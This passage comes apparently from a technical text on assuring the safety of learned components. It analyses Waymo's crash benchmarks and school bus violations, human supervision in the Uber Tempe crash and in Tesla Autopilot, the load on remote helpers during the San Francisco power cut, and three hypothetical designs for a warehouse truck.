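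The crash descriptions are a more serious weakness because the operators write them. Jang used a language model to extract facts from the descriptions and compared them with other data fields in the same reports. In 26 crashes, the damaged areas indicated that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the model reached that conclusion from the description in only seven of them. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but they depend on the same descriptions.

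Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, since Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy districts it serves and IIHS uses the whole urban area. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 90 percent below its benchmark but only 47 percent below the IIHS one. The IIHS comparison is unfair to Waymo because it compares busy streets with quieter ones and includes minor injuries in Waymo's count that people often don't report. Waymo's rate is still lower than both benchmarks, so the direction of the result is much more certain than its size.

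An empty car has fewer people to injure, which biases injury comparisons in favor of driverless cars. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Across several operators, Jang found that 28 percent of driverless-car crashes injured someone, compared with 66 percent for human drivers. Among occupied driverless cars the share was 44 percent, so empty vehicles account for about 42 percent of the apparent gap in severity. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with airbag inflation are also 82 percent less frequent. This answers the objection well for the overall crash rate but does not remove the bias from the injury figures.

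Together, these results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average driver on the surface streets of these cities. The results do not cover motorways, snow or other companies.

By these figures, the human benchmark is also far from the targets used elsewhere in safety engineering. At an average of 25 miles an hour, the human rate of serious crashes is about 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and Waymo's is about 3 × 10⁻⁷. If every such crash were a dangerous failure of the driver, human drivers would fall in the SIL 1 band and Waymo in the SIL 2 band. This conversion is rough because other road users cause many of the crashes. In the IIHS sample, the Waymo car was definitely or possibly the main contributor in only ten of 64 crashes. But an absolute target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, as for airliners, would be about 5,000 times stricter than the human rate.

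### When a better average hides a new harm

Koopman and Widen, in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, object that total harm can fall while the risk to some people rises. Suppose a city has 100 serious injuries a year, ten of them to pedestrians. If driverless cars reduced the total to 50 but injured 20 pedestrians, the danger to pedestrians would double. Pedestrians would bear a risk from which passengers benefit. Koopman and Widen therefore want developers to show a positive risk balance, and also that they have avoided such transfers of risk and that the computer does not drive negligently.

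The crash data so far do not show that risk has shifted to pedestrians or cyclists. Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from the benchmark, and nine that injured cyclists, compared with 65. The earlier IIHS sample contained only three cyclist crashes, and its confidence interval of 0.38 to 3.69 times the human rate was consistent with either a lower or a higher rate than that of human drivers.

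A driverless car that brakes abruptly could also create a new risk for the drivers behind it. IIHS found that other vehicles hit Waymo cars from behind 40 percent less often than they hit human-driven cars, though the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, mainly because other types have fallen further.

Such comparisons can reveal a transfer only if the data have a category for the people affected, and they have none for children getting off a school bus. All American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin documented 19 cases in which Waymo cars had passed such buses. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that in one case the car drove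 on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

Nobody was injured, so these violations do not affect the injury rates. A human driver would probably have lost their licence long before committing 19 violations. Comparing the fleet to one driver is harsh because the violations are spread across many cars, but all those cars run much the same software.

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that federal investigators counted six vehicles passing the same bus during a violation on 12 January 2026. Only one was the Waymo car under investigation, which stopped, then drove on after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. Waymo may therefore be no worse than other traffic around school buses. Koopman and Widen argue that this would be a poor defence if the software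 drives negligently in a situation its developers know about.

Koopman (2025) concludes that engineers should treat safety as a set of constraints that a vehicle must satisfy together, instead of minimising a single total. Waymo counters that delay also leads to deaths, citing a RAND study in which deploying cars early, when they were only slightly safer than people, prevented more harm than waiting for much better ones. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students were getting on and off buses. Waymo refused, although pausing for those few hours a day would have removed the known hazard and kept most of the benefit.

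### One collision and two benchmarks

Engineers can also judge each collision against what an attentive, sober driver would have done. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, leaving her with minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before it hit her (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). The company's model predicted that an attentive driver would have hit her at about 14. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 miles an hour as at 6.

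This comparison starts with both drivers at 17 miles an hour, when the emergency has already begun. But other children and a crossing guard were nearby, and a careful driver might have been going more slowly before anyone ran out. Driving one mile an hour slower could have mattered as much as the fast reaction. With constant braking, the square of the speed falls in proportion to the distance, so a car that began at √(17² − 6²), or about 16 miles an hour, would have stopped in the distance the Waymo car took to slow from 17 to 6. This is approximate because the child was moving too, and the timing would have differed a little.

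The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, is investigating how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools at the start and end of the day. A fair benchmark for this behavior must cover the car's approach to the school as well as the last second before a possible collision.

### Whether the evidence survives an update

Waymo had updated how its software handles school buses by 17 November 2025. The Austin school district reported a 20th citation by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo then filed a recall covering more than 3,000 vehicles, although the remedy was the software update those vehicles already had.

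The violations continued, and the Austin count reached 23 by late January. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo reported the remedy complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

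Simple arithmetic supports part of that reply. In autumn 2025, Waymo received slightly more than one citation per school week in Austin. At that rate, it would have received more than 20 in the roughly 20 school weeks between March and early November 2026. By the 3/p rule, 20 weeks without a citation support a claim of fewer than about one every seven weeks. This assumes that the cars met as many buses as before and that the cameras and police caught violations just as reliably. The November update did not solve the problem, but something later probably reduced it.

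The fleet's crash statistics could not have revealed any of this. Waymo pools all its driverless miles because individual software versions have too few crashes to compare. An update that made the cars worse around school buses and slightly better everywhere else would improve the total. Waymo says it evaluates every new release against its own criteria before deploying it and uses the crash record only as a later check. The evidence for the sixth premise therefore comes mainly from pre-release tests, which outsiders cannot reproduce from the published crash data.

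Developers who build on someone else's model have even less control. Lee and colleagues warn that suppliers of large AI models can change them without notice, so the version in use may no longer be the one the developer assessed. To keep its safety case valid, a manufacturer would have to prevent such changes by contract or run the model on its own hardware.

### UL 4600 and the United Nations rules

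Standards for driverless vehicles call for a safety case because neither crash totals nor a list of rules is enough for the six premises. The best known is UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, which Autonomous Vehicle International credits Koopman with originating. It was first published in 2020, and its third edition followed in 2023. It calls for developers to argue that the vehicle is safe without human supervision, but it does not set an acceptable crash rate. It also provides long lists of topics for developers to consider, including many that a driver used to handle.

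McDermid and colleagues describe standards in this field as generally goal-setting, meaning that they state what a developer must achieve and name methods only in broad terms. This suits tasks that nobody can fully specify, but two assessors may disagree on how much evidence is enough. UL 4600 is also voluntary, so its influence depends on developers, insurers and courts.

United Nations Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, sets approval requirements for cars that keep their lane by themselves while a driver remains available to take over. The system must avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and the regulation uses a model of a competent and careful driver as a guide to what is preventable. This benchmark is stricter than the average human driver in Waymo's crash comparisons, because the modeled driver is never drunk or distracted.

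A broader UN regulation is meant to cover automated driving systems in general, including those without a driver. The UN forum for vehicle regulations had scheduled a vote on it for June 2026. The draft combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case, tests, and monitoring of vehicles in service. This monitoring matters most for the first and last premises, because the list of tasks and the software keep changing after approval.

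The United States does not use UN approvals. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA investigates defects afterwards, as it did with the school buses. NHTSA requires operators to report crashes but not mileage. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the president of IIHS warns that the present system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes between 2021 and 2024 that a person might have reported to the police, but without the mileage they could not calculate whether human drivers would have had more or fewer.

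## People who remain as supervisors and remote helpers

Waymo's cars have no driver, but a person can still help remotely when a car sends a request. Other systems use a learned component to do the task and rely on a person in the driver's seat or control room to catch its errors. Engineers need to know how often this human safeguard catches errors.

A supervisor stops an error only if she notices it, understands what is wrong, has enough time and has a control that works. If each of these four conditions holds 95 percent of the time when the earlier ones hold, she stops 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent, of errors, and nearly one in five gets through. To let through no more than one in ten, the most that SIL 1 allows, each condition has to hold about 97.4 percent of the time.

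The supervisor must also not fail for the same reason as the machine. Fog can hide a pedestrian from both the camera and the driver. Multiplying their miss rates would then make the pair look much safer than it is, as with two similar detectors.

### Less practice and less attention

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave operators an arbitrary collection of other tasks. These include taking over when the automation fails, usually because something is already wrong with the process and unusual actions are needed. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while inexperienced operators made it swing around the target. Manual skills fade without use, so a veteran who has only watched the plant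 for years may control it like a beginner.

At ENEOS, operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes. Someone hired after the learned controller took over may never have done this on the real column. Simulators can preserve some of the skill and let trainers stage rare faults, but only faults that someone has thought of. Switching the controller off for an occasional shift would give operators real practice, but the column would use some extra steam.

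Supervisors can also fail to monitor an automated system adequately, a problem known as automation complacency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reviews research on it. Researchers have found complacency in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control and aviation accidents. It is weaker in simple tasks, and people are less likely to detect a failure when the automation rarely fails.

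Supervisors can miss a larger share of errors when errors become rare, which can cancel much of the benefit of a better machine. Suppose a learned controller makes one dangerous error every 100 hours and its supervisor misses one in ten. One error then gets through every 1,000 hours. Engineers improve the controller until it makes one error every 1,000 hours, but the supervisor now sees so few that she misses half of them. One error then gets through every 2,000 hours, so the whole arrangement is only twice as safe even though the controller is ten times better. If the engineers kept the old miss rate in their assurance case, they would calculate one missed error every 10,000 hours.

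The supervisor's miss rate is also hard to measure. By the 3/p rule, she must catch 29 errors in a row to show that she misses fewer than one in ten. If errors occur once every 1,000 hours, that takes about 29,000 hours of observation. Staged errors make the test much shorter, but they also keep her alert, so the result holds in service only if staged errors continue there at a similar rate.

### The collision in Tempe

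The experimental Uber car that killed a woman in Tempe in March 2018 had a trained supervisor behind the wheel. The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour on a lit road at night, and the woman was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the supervisor.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
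|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown", never in the car's path | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object partly in the lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
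| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |

The car hit her at 39 miles an hour, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

Each time the software reclassified the woman walking across the road, it treated her as a new object and no longer used her earlier positions to predict her path. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

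Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. If the car could still avoid a collision after the delay, it would brake at up to 7 metres per second squared. Otherwise, it would only slow gradually. Braking at the full 7 metres per second squared from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed to under 20 miles an hour, ignoring the time the brakes needed to build up force. Uber relied on the operator to act during the delay, but the car did not alert her when it began.

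About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the software warned that it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. One measurement is weak evidence about drivers in general, but it shows that the alarm 0.2 seconds before impact came far too late. At 44 miles an hour, the car needed about 21 metres to stop with maximum braking, a distance it covered in 1.1 seconds at constant speed. To allow three seconds for the takeover, the alarm would have had to sound at least 4.1 seconds before impact, when the software still classified the woman as a vehicle outside the car's path. Supervisors who wait for the machine's alarm depend on the same perception they are there to check.

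Even without an alarm, the operator could have seen the woman. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to respond. Police found that a driver could see an officer dressed like the woman from 637 feet away, although that driver was going 5 miles an hour and knew where to look.

The operator's phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and occurred on the same stretch of road one lap earlier. She had completed the route 73 times with the software in control.

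Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking because its radar and Volvo's used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation came from the manufacturer and assumed ideal sensors, but a test-track reconstruction by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also found that the car either stopped in time or slowed significantly. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency, worked out with Volvo which braking commands should take priority, and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

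About five months before the crash, Uber had also removed the second person from its test cars. That person had recorded unusual events on a laptop, a job the driver then had to do on a tablet. Inward-facing cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. The few checks Uber made between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. That order is reasonable for explaining one crash, since she was breaking a rule she knew, but the contributing factors matter more for designing the next system. The NTSB concludes that "humans are very poor at this task", so a company that relies on a human supervisor as a safeguard has to expect that safeguard to fail.

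### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver has to watch the road. The NTSB listed driver inattention and overreliance on automation among the probable causes of crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. After the Williston crash, it recommended that six manufacturers find better ways to sense whether drivers are engaged.

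By March 2021, NHTSA was reviewing 23 Tesla crashes, according to news reports cited by Ladkin. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after NHTSA found that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. The remedy was a software update with stronger warnings. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it judged that the system for keeping drivers engaged had been too weak for what Autopilot allowed them to do. It also opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because cars with the update had also crashed.

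A sensor in the steering wheel can detect a hand but not where the driver is looking. A camera can track the driver's eyes, but a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. After the Tempe crash, Uber installed a camera that sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. It also brought back the second person and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. These measures are sensible, but anyone who claims that the driver is a safeguard also needs to measure the share of the software's errors that drivers catch in time.

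### How many remote helpers a fleet needs

A driverless car has no one on board to supervise it, so the operating company provides help remotely. Some companies let a person steer the car from a distance. Waymo has "fleet response" agents who answer queries from the car's software, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). An agent who takes ten seconds to answer cannot prevent a collision one second away, so the car has to be safe by itself while it waits. The agent can help only with slower decisions, such as whether to go around a blocked lane. Agents can also make mistakes. In Austin, a remote worker's wrong answer led a Waymo car to pass a stopped school bus.

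One helper can serve many cars because each car rarely requests help. If 1,000 cars each send one request every two hours and each request takes one minute to handle, the fleet's 500 requests an hour keep about eight helpers busy. With 12 helpers on duty and requests arriving at random, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about three seconds.

If requests become 20 times as frequent, the work rises to 10,000 minutes an hour, enough for about 167 helpers. The 12 on duty can answer only 720 requests an hour. If each car stops until it gets an answer, about three-quarters of the fleet would be standing still after ten minutes. Eventually only 72 cars would be moving at any time, because 72 cars that each ask every six minutes produce the 12 requests a minute that the helpers can handle. Another 12 would be getting help, and the remaining 916 would wait about 76 minutes each.

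The safety analysis has to treat a fleet of self-driving cars and its remote helpers as one system. It is reasonable for one car to stop when it can't determine how to proceed, but hundreds of cars stopping at once creates a new hazard.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected 130,000 customers at its peak, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A spike in requests created a backlog, and some of the delayed answers added to the congestion.

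The 7,000 crossings show that the cars could often manage, but they do not show how large the spike in requests was. Even if every crossing had needed a one-minute answer, requests spread evenly over ten hours would have kept only about 12 helpers busy. The timing and length of the requests must therefore have mattered more than the daily total, as must the cars that got stuck, which the total does not include. Outsiders cannot tell how far the service was from coping without the number of helpers on duty and the waiting times.

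Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disabled cellular networks. More helpers would not solve that problem, because a car without a connection cannot receive an answer. One event can thus increase the cars' need for help, overload the helpers and cut the connection between cars and helpers. This is a common-cause failure, although the helpers and the software seem independent on an ordinary day.

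The delays affected people outside the cars. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports from a later hearing that at least three Waymo vehicles directly hindered emergency services. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and firefighters on their way to two fires found the road blocked. Waymo apologised and said the surge had also slowed its answers on the hotline that emergency crews use to get blocked roads cleared.

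Adding staff in proportion to the backlog might not have been enough either. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so helpers may have to move cars in a certain order. A service that treats each request separately cannot do that.

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The distinction helps identify who should fix the problem, but the safety case has to cover both kinds of failure. A developer could reduce the load on remote helpers by letting cars cross dark signals without confirmation once tests justify it, or by having them leave the traffic lane before they stop. The company could also withdraw part of the fleet as soon as the queue of requests starts to grow. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance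 Journal that the outage shows a need to regulate how operators use remote assistance. A regulator could begin by asking for a test with many simultaneous requests and a broken connection.

### Handover in a control room

Control-room operators are a more promising safeguard than drivers because they often have minutes to respond, rather than seconds. *Artificial Intelligence and Functional Safety*, a set of slides by Wiggins and Hume for the 61508 Association, describes what can go wrong when control passes from one system to another or to a person. The handover can be too slow or too fast, it can happen too often, and the change itself can cause a failure.

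Suppose the pressure vessel's shutdown valve acts at 10 bar, the normal pressure is 8 bar, and a fault raises the pressure by 0.1 bar a minute. The operator then has 20 minutes before a shutdown. If she needs two minutes to notice the fault, ten to find the cause and three to correct it, she can finish with five minutes to spare. If a learned controller runs the process at 9 bar to save energy, she has only ten minutes, and the valve will act before she finishes. She is then no longer a safeguard against that fault, even though her job and training have not changed.

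Wiggins and Hume add that a controller which keeps learning in service can change the rate of handovers and of demands on the safety system, so assumptions about these rates are valid only for a limited time. The frequency and timing of handovers also matter when one operator supervises several units. She might manage one handover per shift from each of ten units, but not ten at once after a dip in the power supply.

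Having time to respond helps little if the operator can't tell that anything is wrong. Adelard divides the work of handling an error into stages: suspecting it, confirming it, finding its cause, limiting the harm, and correcting the fault. An operator may never suspect an output that is wrong but plausible. Operators may also trust a system too much because it did well on easy cases, or ignore a correct alarm because earlier ones were false.

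Adelard considers explanations from the AI appropriate only if they are correct and the operator can understand them, and finds that current methods do not meet this standard. Logs, raw readings and the ability to return to an earlier trusted state are more useful because the operator can check or use them without having to believe the AI. Adelard also expects operators to be able, in a sense, to do the task themselves. This conflicts with a commercial reason for buying AI, which is to employ less skilled, cheaper staff. A plant that saves money this way can't also count those staff as a safeguard against the AI's errors.

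### When oversight deserves credit

Adelard describes three forms of oversight, in which a person gives the AI each task, approves its key decisions, or watches and intervenes when necessary. It considers approval the most realistic form for nuclear sites, and suggests the first form for more critical uses or an introductory phase. Approval has an advantage over watching because nothing happens until the person acts, so a distracted supervisor causes a delay instead of an accident. This advantage disappears if the supervisor approves everything by habit.

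How many of the detector's errors a supervisor catches depends on what she can see. Suppose the detector in the robot cell wrongly reports an empty cell once in 1,000 restarts, and a worker at the window has to approve each restart. If she looks through the window and catches nine of every ten errors, the robot restarts with someone inside once in 10,000 restarts. If the site replaces the window with a screen showing the detector's own camera image, neither she nor the detector can see a person hidden from the camera behind a pallet. She might then catch only two errors in ten, which gives one wrong restart in 1,250.

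The assurance case can credit the supervisor with the share of errors she caught in a realistic test, with the usual workload, the actual display and errors as rare as those in service. Until someone has run such a test, it is prudent to assume she will catch none, and the rest of the system has to meet the limit without her. She also needs to be tested again when the site gives her a second cell to watch, or when retraining changes which people the detector misses.

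## One warehouse truck designed in each of the three roles

A driverless truck carries pallets along warehouse aisles where people pick goods from the shelves. The truck and its figures are invented, but engineers could build such a truck with a learned component in any of the three roles.

In design A, conventional software steers the truck along a fixed route, and only a learned camera system stops it for people. In design B, a learned planner chooses the path and speed, and a certified laser scanner stops the truck when anything comes too close. Both designs keep an attendant who checks each load, walks the aisles at the start of the shift and restarts the truck after a stop. Design C has design B's planner and scanner but no attendant, so learned software must also do the parts of the driver's job that the attendant still did, such as judging whether a load leans, whether the floor is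 wet and whether anything sticks out into the aisle above the scanner's beam.

Two things go wrong for each truck. A picker kneels in the aisle to reach the lowest shelf, and the learned component fails to recognise her. Later, someone parks a forklift in a side aisle with its forks raised to 1.2 metres and sticking out into the truck's path.

### Design A: a camera system stops the truck

At 2 metres per second, the truck needs 1.6 metres to stop for a stationary person. The network classifies the kneeling picker as part of the shelf in every frame, so the controller never receives a stop command and the truck hits her at full speed unless she hears it coming and jumps aside. If she does, the log contains neither a stop nor a collision. A site could therefore run this truck for months without a recorded incident, even though its detector misses kneeling people.

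The raised forks cause a different accident. The camera system is trained to detect people, not forks, so the truck keeps driving. The forks push into the upper half of its load, and boxes fall on anyone standing nearby. Engineers could train the network to stop for forks too, but they would have to anticipate each kind of obstacle, including ladders, hanging straps and half-open roller doors.

The camera system would also have trouble meeting ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless trucks. TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021) explains that the 2020 edition requires Performance Level d for controlling both person detection and braking. Invanta's learned sensor is certified to SIL 1, about one grade too low.

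The usual test objects are poorly suited to testing a learned detector. Bostelman and Shackleford, in *Performance Measurements Towards Improved Manufacturing Vehicle Safety*, describe those in the American standard B56.5 as it stood in 2005. One is a cylinder 600 millimetres long and 200 across that lies in the truck's path, and the other is an upright cylinder 400 millimetres tall and 70 across. Passing the test doesn't show that a network detects people, because a network trained to stop for cylinders could pass and still miss the picker. A network might also fail by ignoring both cylinders even though it recognises people perfectly.

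### Design B: a scanner stops the truck

The planner in design B also misses the kneeling picker, but the scanner measures the distance to her without needing to recognise her, and the truck stops. The attendant walks over, sees her and restarts the truck once she has left. The planner's error delays the truck by a minute. It also leaves a record, because engineers can review every stop the scanner made when the planner would have kept the truck moving.

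Under the functional safety standards, as Morikawa and Matsubara explain, a sufficiently independent monitor takes over the integrity level that the learned component would otherwise have needed, and engineers can treat the learned component as not safety-related. In this design the scanner is the monitor, so engineers have to prove that it detects kneeling people at its actual mounting height, that the brakes work with the heaviest load and that the planner cannot alter the scanner's settings. They do not have to prove that the planner recognises kneeling people.

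That proof covers only what the scanner's beam can reach. To detect a cylinder 200 millimetres across lying on the floor, a horizontal beam has to pass less than 200 millimetres above the ground. The raised forks are a metre higher, so the beam passes underneath them and the truck drives its load into the forks, as it did in design A. Bostelman and Shackleford, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, found that such scanners work well for upright obstacles on the floor, but that covering overhanging ones takes many sensors.

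For the raised forks, the planner is therefore a standalone safety function, whatever its official rating. Suppose a site runs 50 of these trucks for 4,000 hours a year each. If their scanners fail at the upper limit of Performance Level d, 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the site would have one dangerous scanner failure every five years. If forks stick out into a truck's path somewhere on the site once a month and the planner misses 5 percent of them, a truck would hit a set of forks every 20 months. Neither event always injures someone, but the fork collisions, which the scanner's certificate doesn't cover, would happen three times as often as the scanner failures. To match the scanners' failure rate, the planner could miss no more than one set of forks in 60. By the 3/p rule, showing this takes about 180 staged encounters without a miss, and engineers would have to repeat them after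 every retraining.

A three-dimensional sensor could close part of the gap. The imager that Bostelman and Shackleford tested in 2009 never detected a pane of glass, and beyond 2 metres it detected two cylinders lying side by side only when a wall or other obstacle was behind them. Sensors have improved since, but Sick's certified 3D camera has only Performance Level c, so it could supplement the scanner but not replace it.

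Changing the warehouse may be easier. The US workplace safety regulator's forklift rule (OSHA, 2018) already requires drivers to lower the forks fully before leaving a truck unattended. An alarm that sounds when a driver gets off with the forks up would make drivers follow that rule more reliably. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the final draft of the current ISO 3691-4, treats the condition of the operating zone as a significant influence on safety and has a separate annex on preparing it.

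The scanner can also detect a person too late. According to TÜV Rheinland, the 2020 edition requires the truck to stop before it touches a stationary person, but does not cover people who approach the truck or step sideways into its path. A detection field of 1.6 metres would be enough for someone standing still, but the truck needs 3.7 metres for someone walking towards it. A buyer of a compliant truck still has to ask which distance the engineers used.

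### Design C: nobody looks after the truck

In design C, the scanner also stops the truck for the kneeling picker, but no attendant comes over. The truck has stopped with its forks raised, and she ducks under them to pull off a hanging strip of plastic wrap. The scanner has no beam there, and the software has to decide when the truck may continue. If the software misses her, the forks come down on her.

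The parked forklift also causes a longer chain of events than before. After the truck hits the forklift's forks, a driver would feel the jolt, get off and restack the boxes. The software has to detect from a camera image that the load now leans. If it classifies the load as stable, the truck takes the next bend and the boxes fall on someone beside it who was never in the scanner's field.

A missed spill is worse because it undermines the safety argument for the scanner, whose detection distance is based on dry-floor braking. On a wet floor, the truck can hit someone even when the scanner detects them as designed. The conventional safeguard therefore depends partly on the learned judgement about the floor.

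OSHA's rule sets out much of what a forklift driver must do, so it is a good starting point for listing the driver's tasks. The right-hand column below adds ways to cover some of these tasks with little or no machine learning.

| Duty in the forklift rule | Who or what could take it over |
|---|---|
| Handle only stable, safely arranged loads | A frame at the loading bay that rejects leaning pallets |
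| Slow down for wet and slippery floors | A speed limit that is safe on a wet floor, or cleaners who can close an aisle |
| Avoid running over loose objects | Regular sweeping |
| Keep enough headroom under pipes and lights | Fixed routes with measured clearances |
| Let nobody stand or pass under raised forks | Lifting only behind a gate that stops the truck when it opens |
| Take a defective truck out of service | A named technician who inspects each truck daily |

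These measures would remove the need for most of the judgement that design C assigns to software. The software would still have to deal mainly with loads that shift in transit and things that drivers noticed but no rule mentions.

Human drivers do not always follow the written rules either. ISHN, a safety magazine, reports that OSHA proposed $88,000 in penalties against the US Postal Service in 2016 over forklift operations in Urbandale, Iowa. Operators moved oversized, off-centre loads and did not slow down enough in turns to keep them from shifting. A learned load check could perform better than these operators and still be worse than a careful driver.

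### The three designs compared

| | A: camera system alone | B: planner and scanner | C: no attendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top safety claim | The camera system misses people no more often than the site can tolerate | The scanner stops the truck for anyone in its beam, and other measures cover the rest | Every safety task of the driver has an owner, and total harm stays below a stated limit |
| Evidence needed | Miss rate per approach, with realistic postures and clothing | Scanner and braking tests, proof of independence, a list of hazards outside the beam | The evidence for B, error rates for loads, spills and overhangs, observation of drivers at work |
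| Main failures | Kneeling, half-hidden or unusually dressed people | Raised forks, people who step out at close range, a dirty or badly mounted scanner | Leaning loads, missed spills, a restart with someone under the forks, tasks nobody listed |
| Redundancy | None | The scanner backs up the planner, but only for obstacles in its beam | As in B, plus loading frames, measured clearances and staff rounds |
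| Monitoring | Checks for frozen images, dirt and poor light, and video samples to find misses | A log of scanner stops and of time with the scanner muted | As in B, plus dropped loads, skids and near misses |
| Safe state | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped clear of fire aisles, with the forks held still until someone has looked beneath them |
| Repeat after retraining | All detection tests | Interference tests, tests for hazards outside the beam, a new count of scanner stops | As in B, plus tests of every judgement that uses the new model |

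Design B is the easiest to defend for a site that expects to retrain often, but this advantage shrinks with every hazard that engineers leave to the planner. Design A makes sense mainly where the truck is so slow or light that a collision would do little harm. In design C, even choosing a safe state takes some judgement, because a stopped truck can block a fire aisle, which OSHA's rule requires to stay clear.

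### How a component changes role without a redesign

The three designs are distinct on paper, but a site can turn one into another without touching the learned component.

The shift between roles is most gradual with a warning camera. Suppose a manually driven forklift gets a learned camera that buzzes when someone is behind it. Drivers look over their shoulder before 95 of every 100 reversals, and a driver who looks always sees the person. The camera misses one person in 20. If the two safeguards fail independently, 0.25 percent of the people behind the truck go unnoticed. After a year of dependable buzzing, drivers look before only 60 of every 100 reversals, and the figure rises to 2 percent. That is still below the 5 percent before the camera was installed, so the accident record gives no reason for concern. But when dirt covers the lens, drivers fail to notice 40 percent of the people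 behind them. The camera began as an extra safeguard and is now the main one, although nobody has tested it for that role.

Muting a scanner, which temporarily stops it from halting the truck, is enough to change the planner's role. Some muting is legitimate, because a truck picking up a pallet has to get close to it and the scanner would otherwise treat the pallet as an obstacle. TÜV Rheinland's summary of the 2020 standard includes a case in which a truck with muted person detection may travel at up to 0.3 metres per second, with more than half a metre of clearance and floor markings or extra warnings. Robotics & Automation News' *Sick launches AGV forklift safety solution* describes a commercial system that lets a truck continue at this speed when its load or forks obscure the scanner.

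The hypothetical truck needs up to 11 centimetres to stop after a brake command at 0.3 metres per second, and 55 centimetres at 1 metre per second. Suppose a supervisor extends the muted zone to the whole loading bay because pallet corners cause too many stops, and later raises the speed there to 1 metre per second. Only the learned planner can then give the brake command in time, so the site has turned design B into design A.

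The temptation is strong because the truck's productivity depends on the scanner. According to *Safety laser scanners boost AGV productivity and safety*, driverless trucks used to rely on contact bumpers and had to move slowly enough for an impact to be harmless. Scanners let them go faster. A fast truck with a muted scanner may therefore be more dangerous than the slow one it replaced.

ISHN's *Disabled machine guarding leads to worker fatality in Florida* reports a worker's death at a wire-mesh machine. OSHA inspectors found that someone had disabled the machine's light curtain, a row of beams that should have switched it off before the worker reached the danger zone. The machine was fixed in place and its controls are a poor model for a learned planner, but with either system someone can decide to do without a working safeguard. Uber made a similar decision when it disabled Volvo's emergency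 brake on its test cars.

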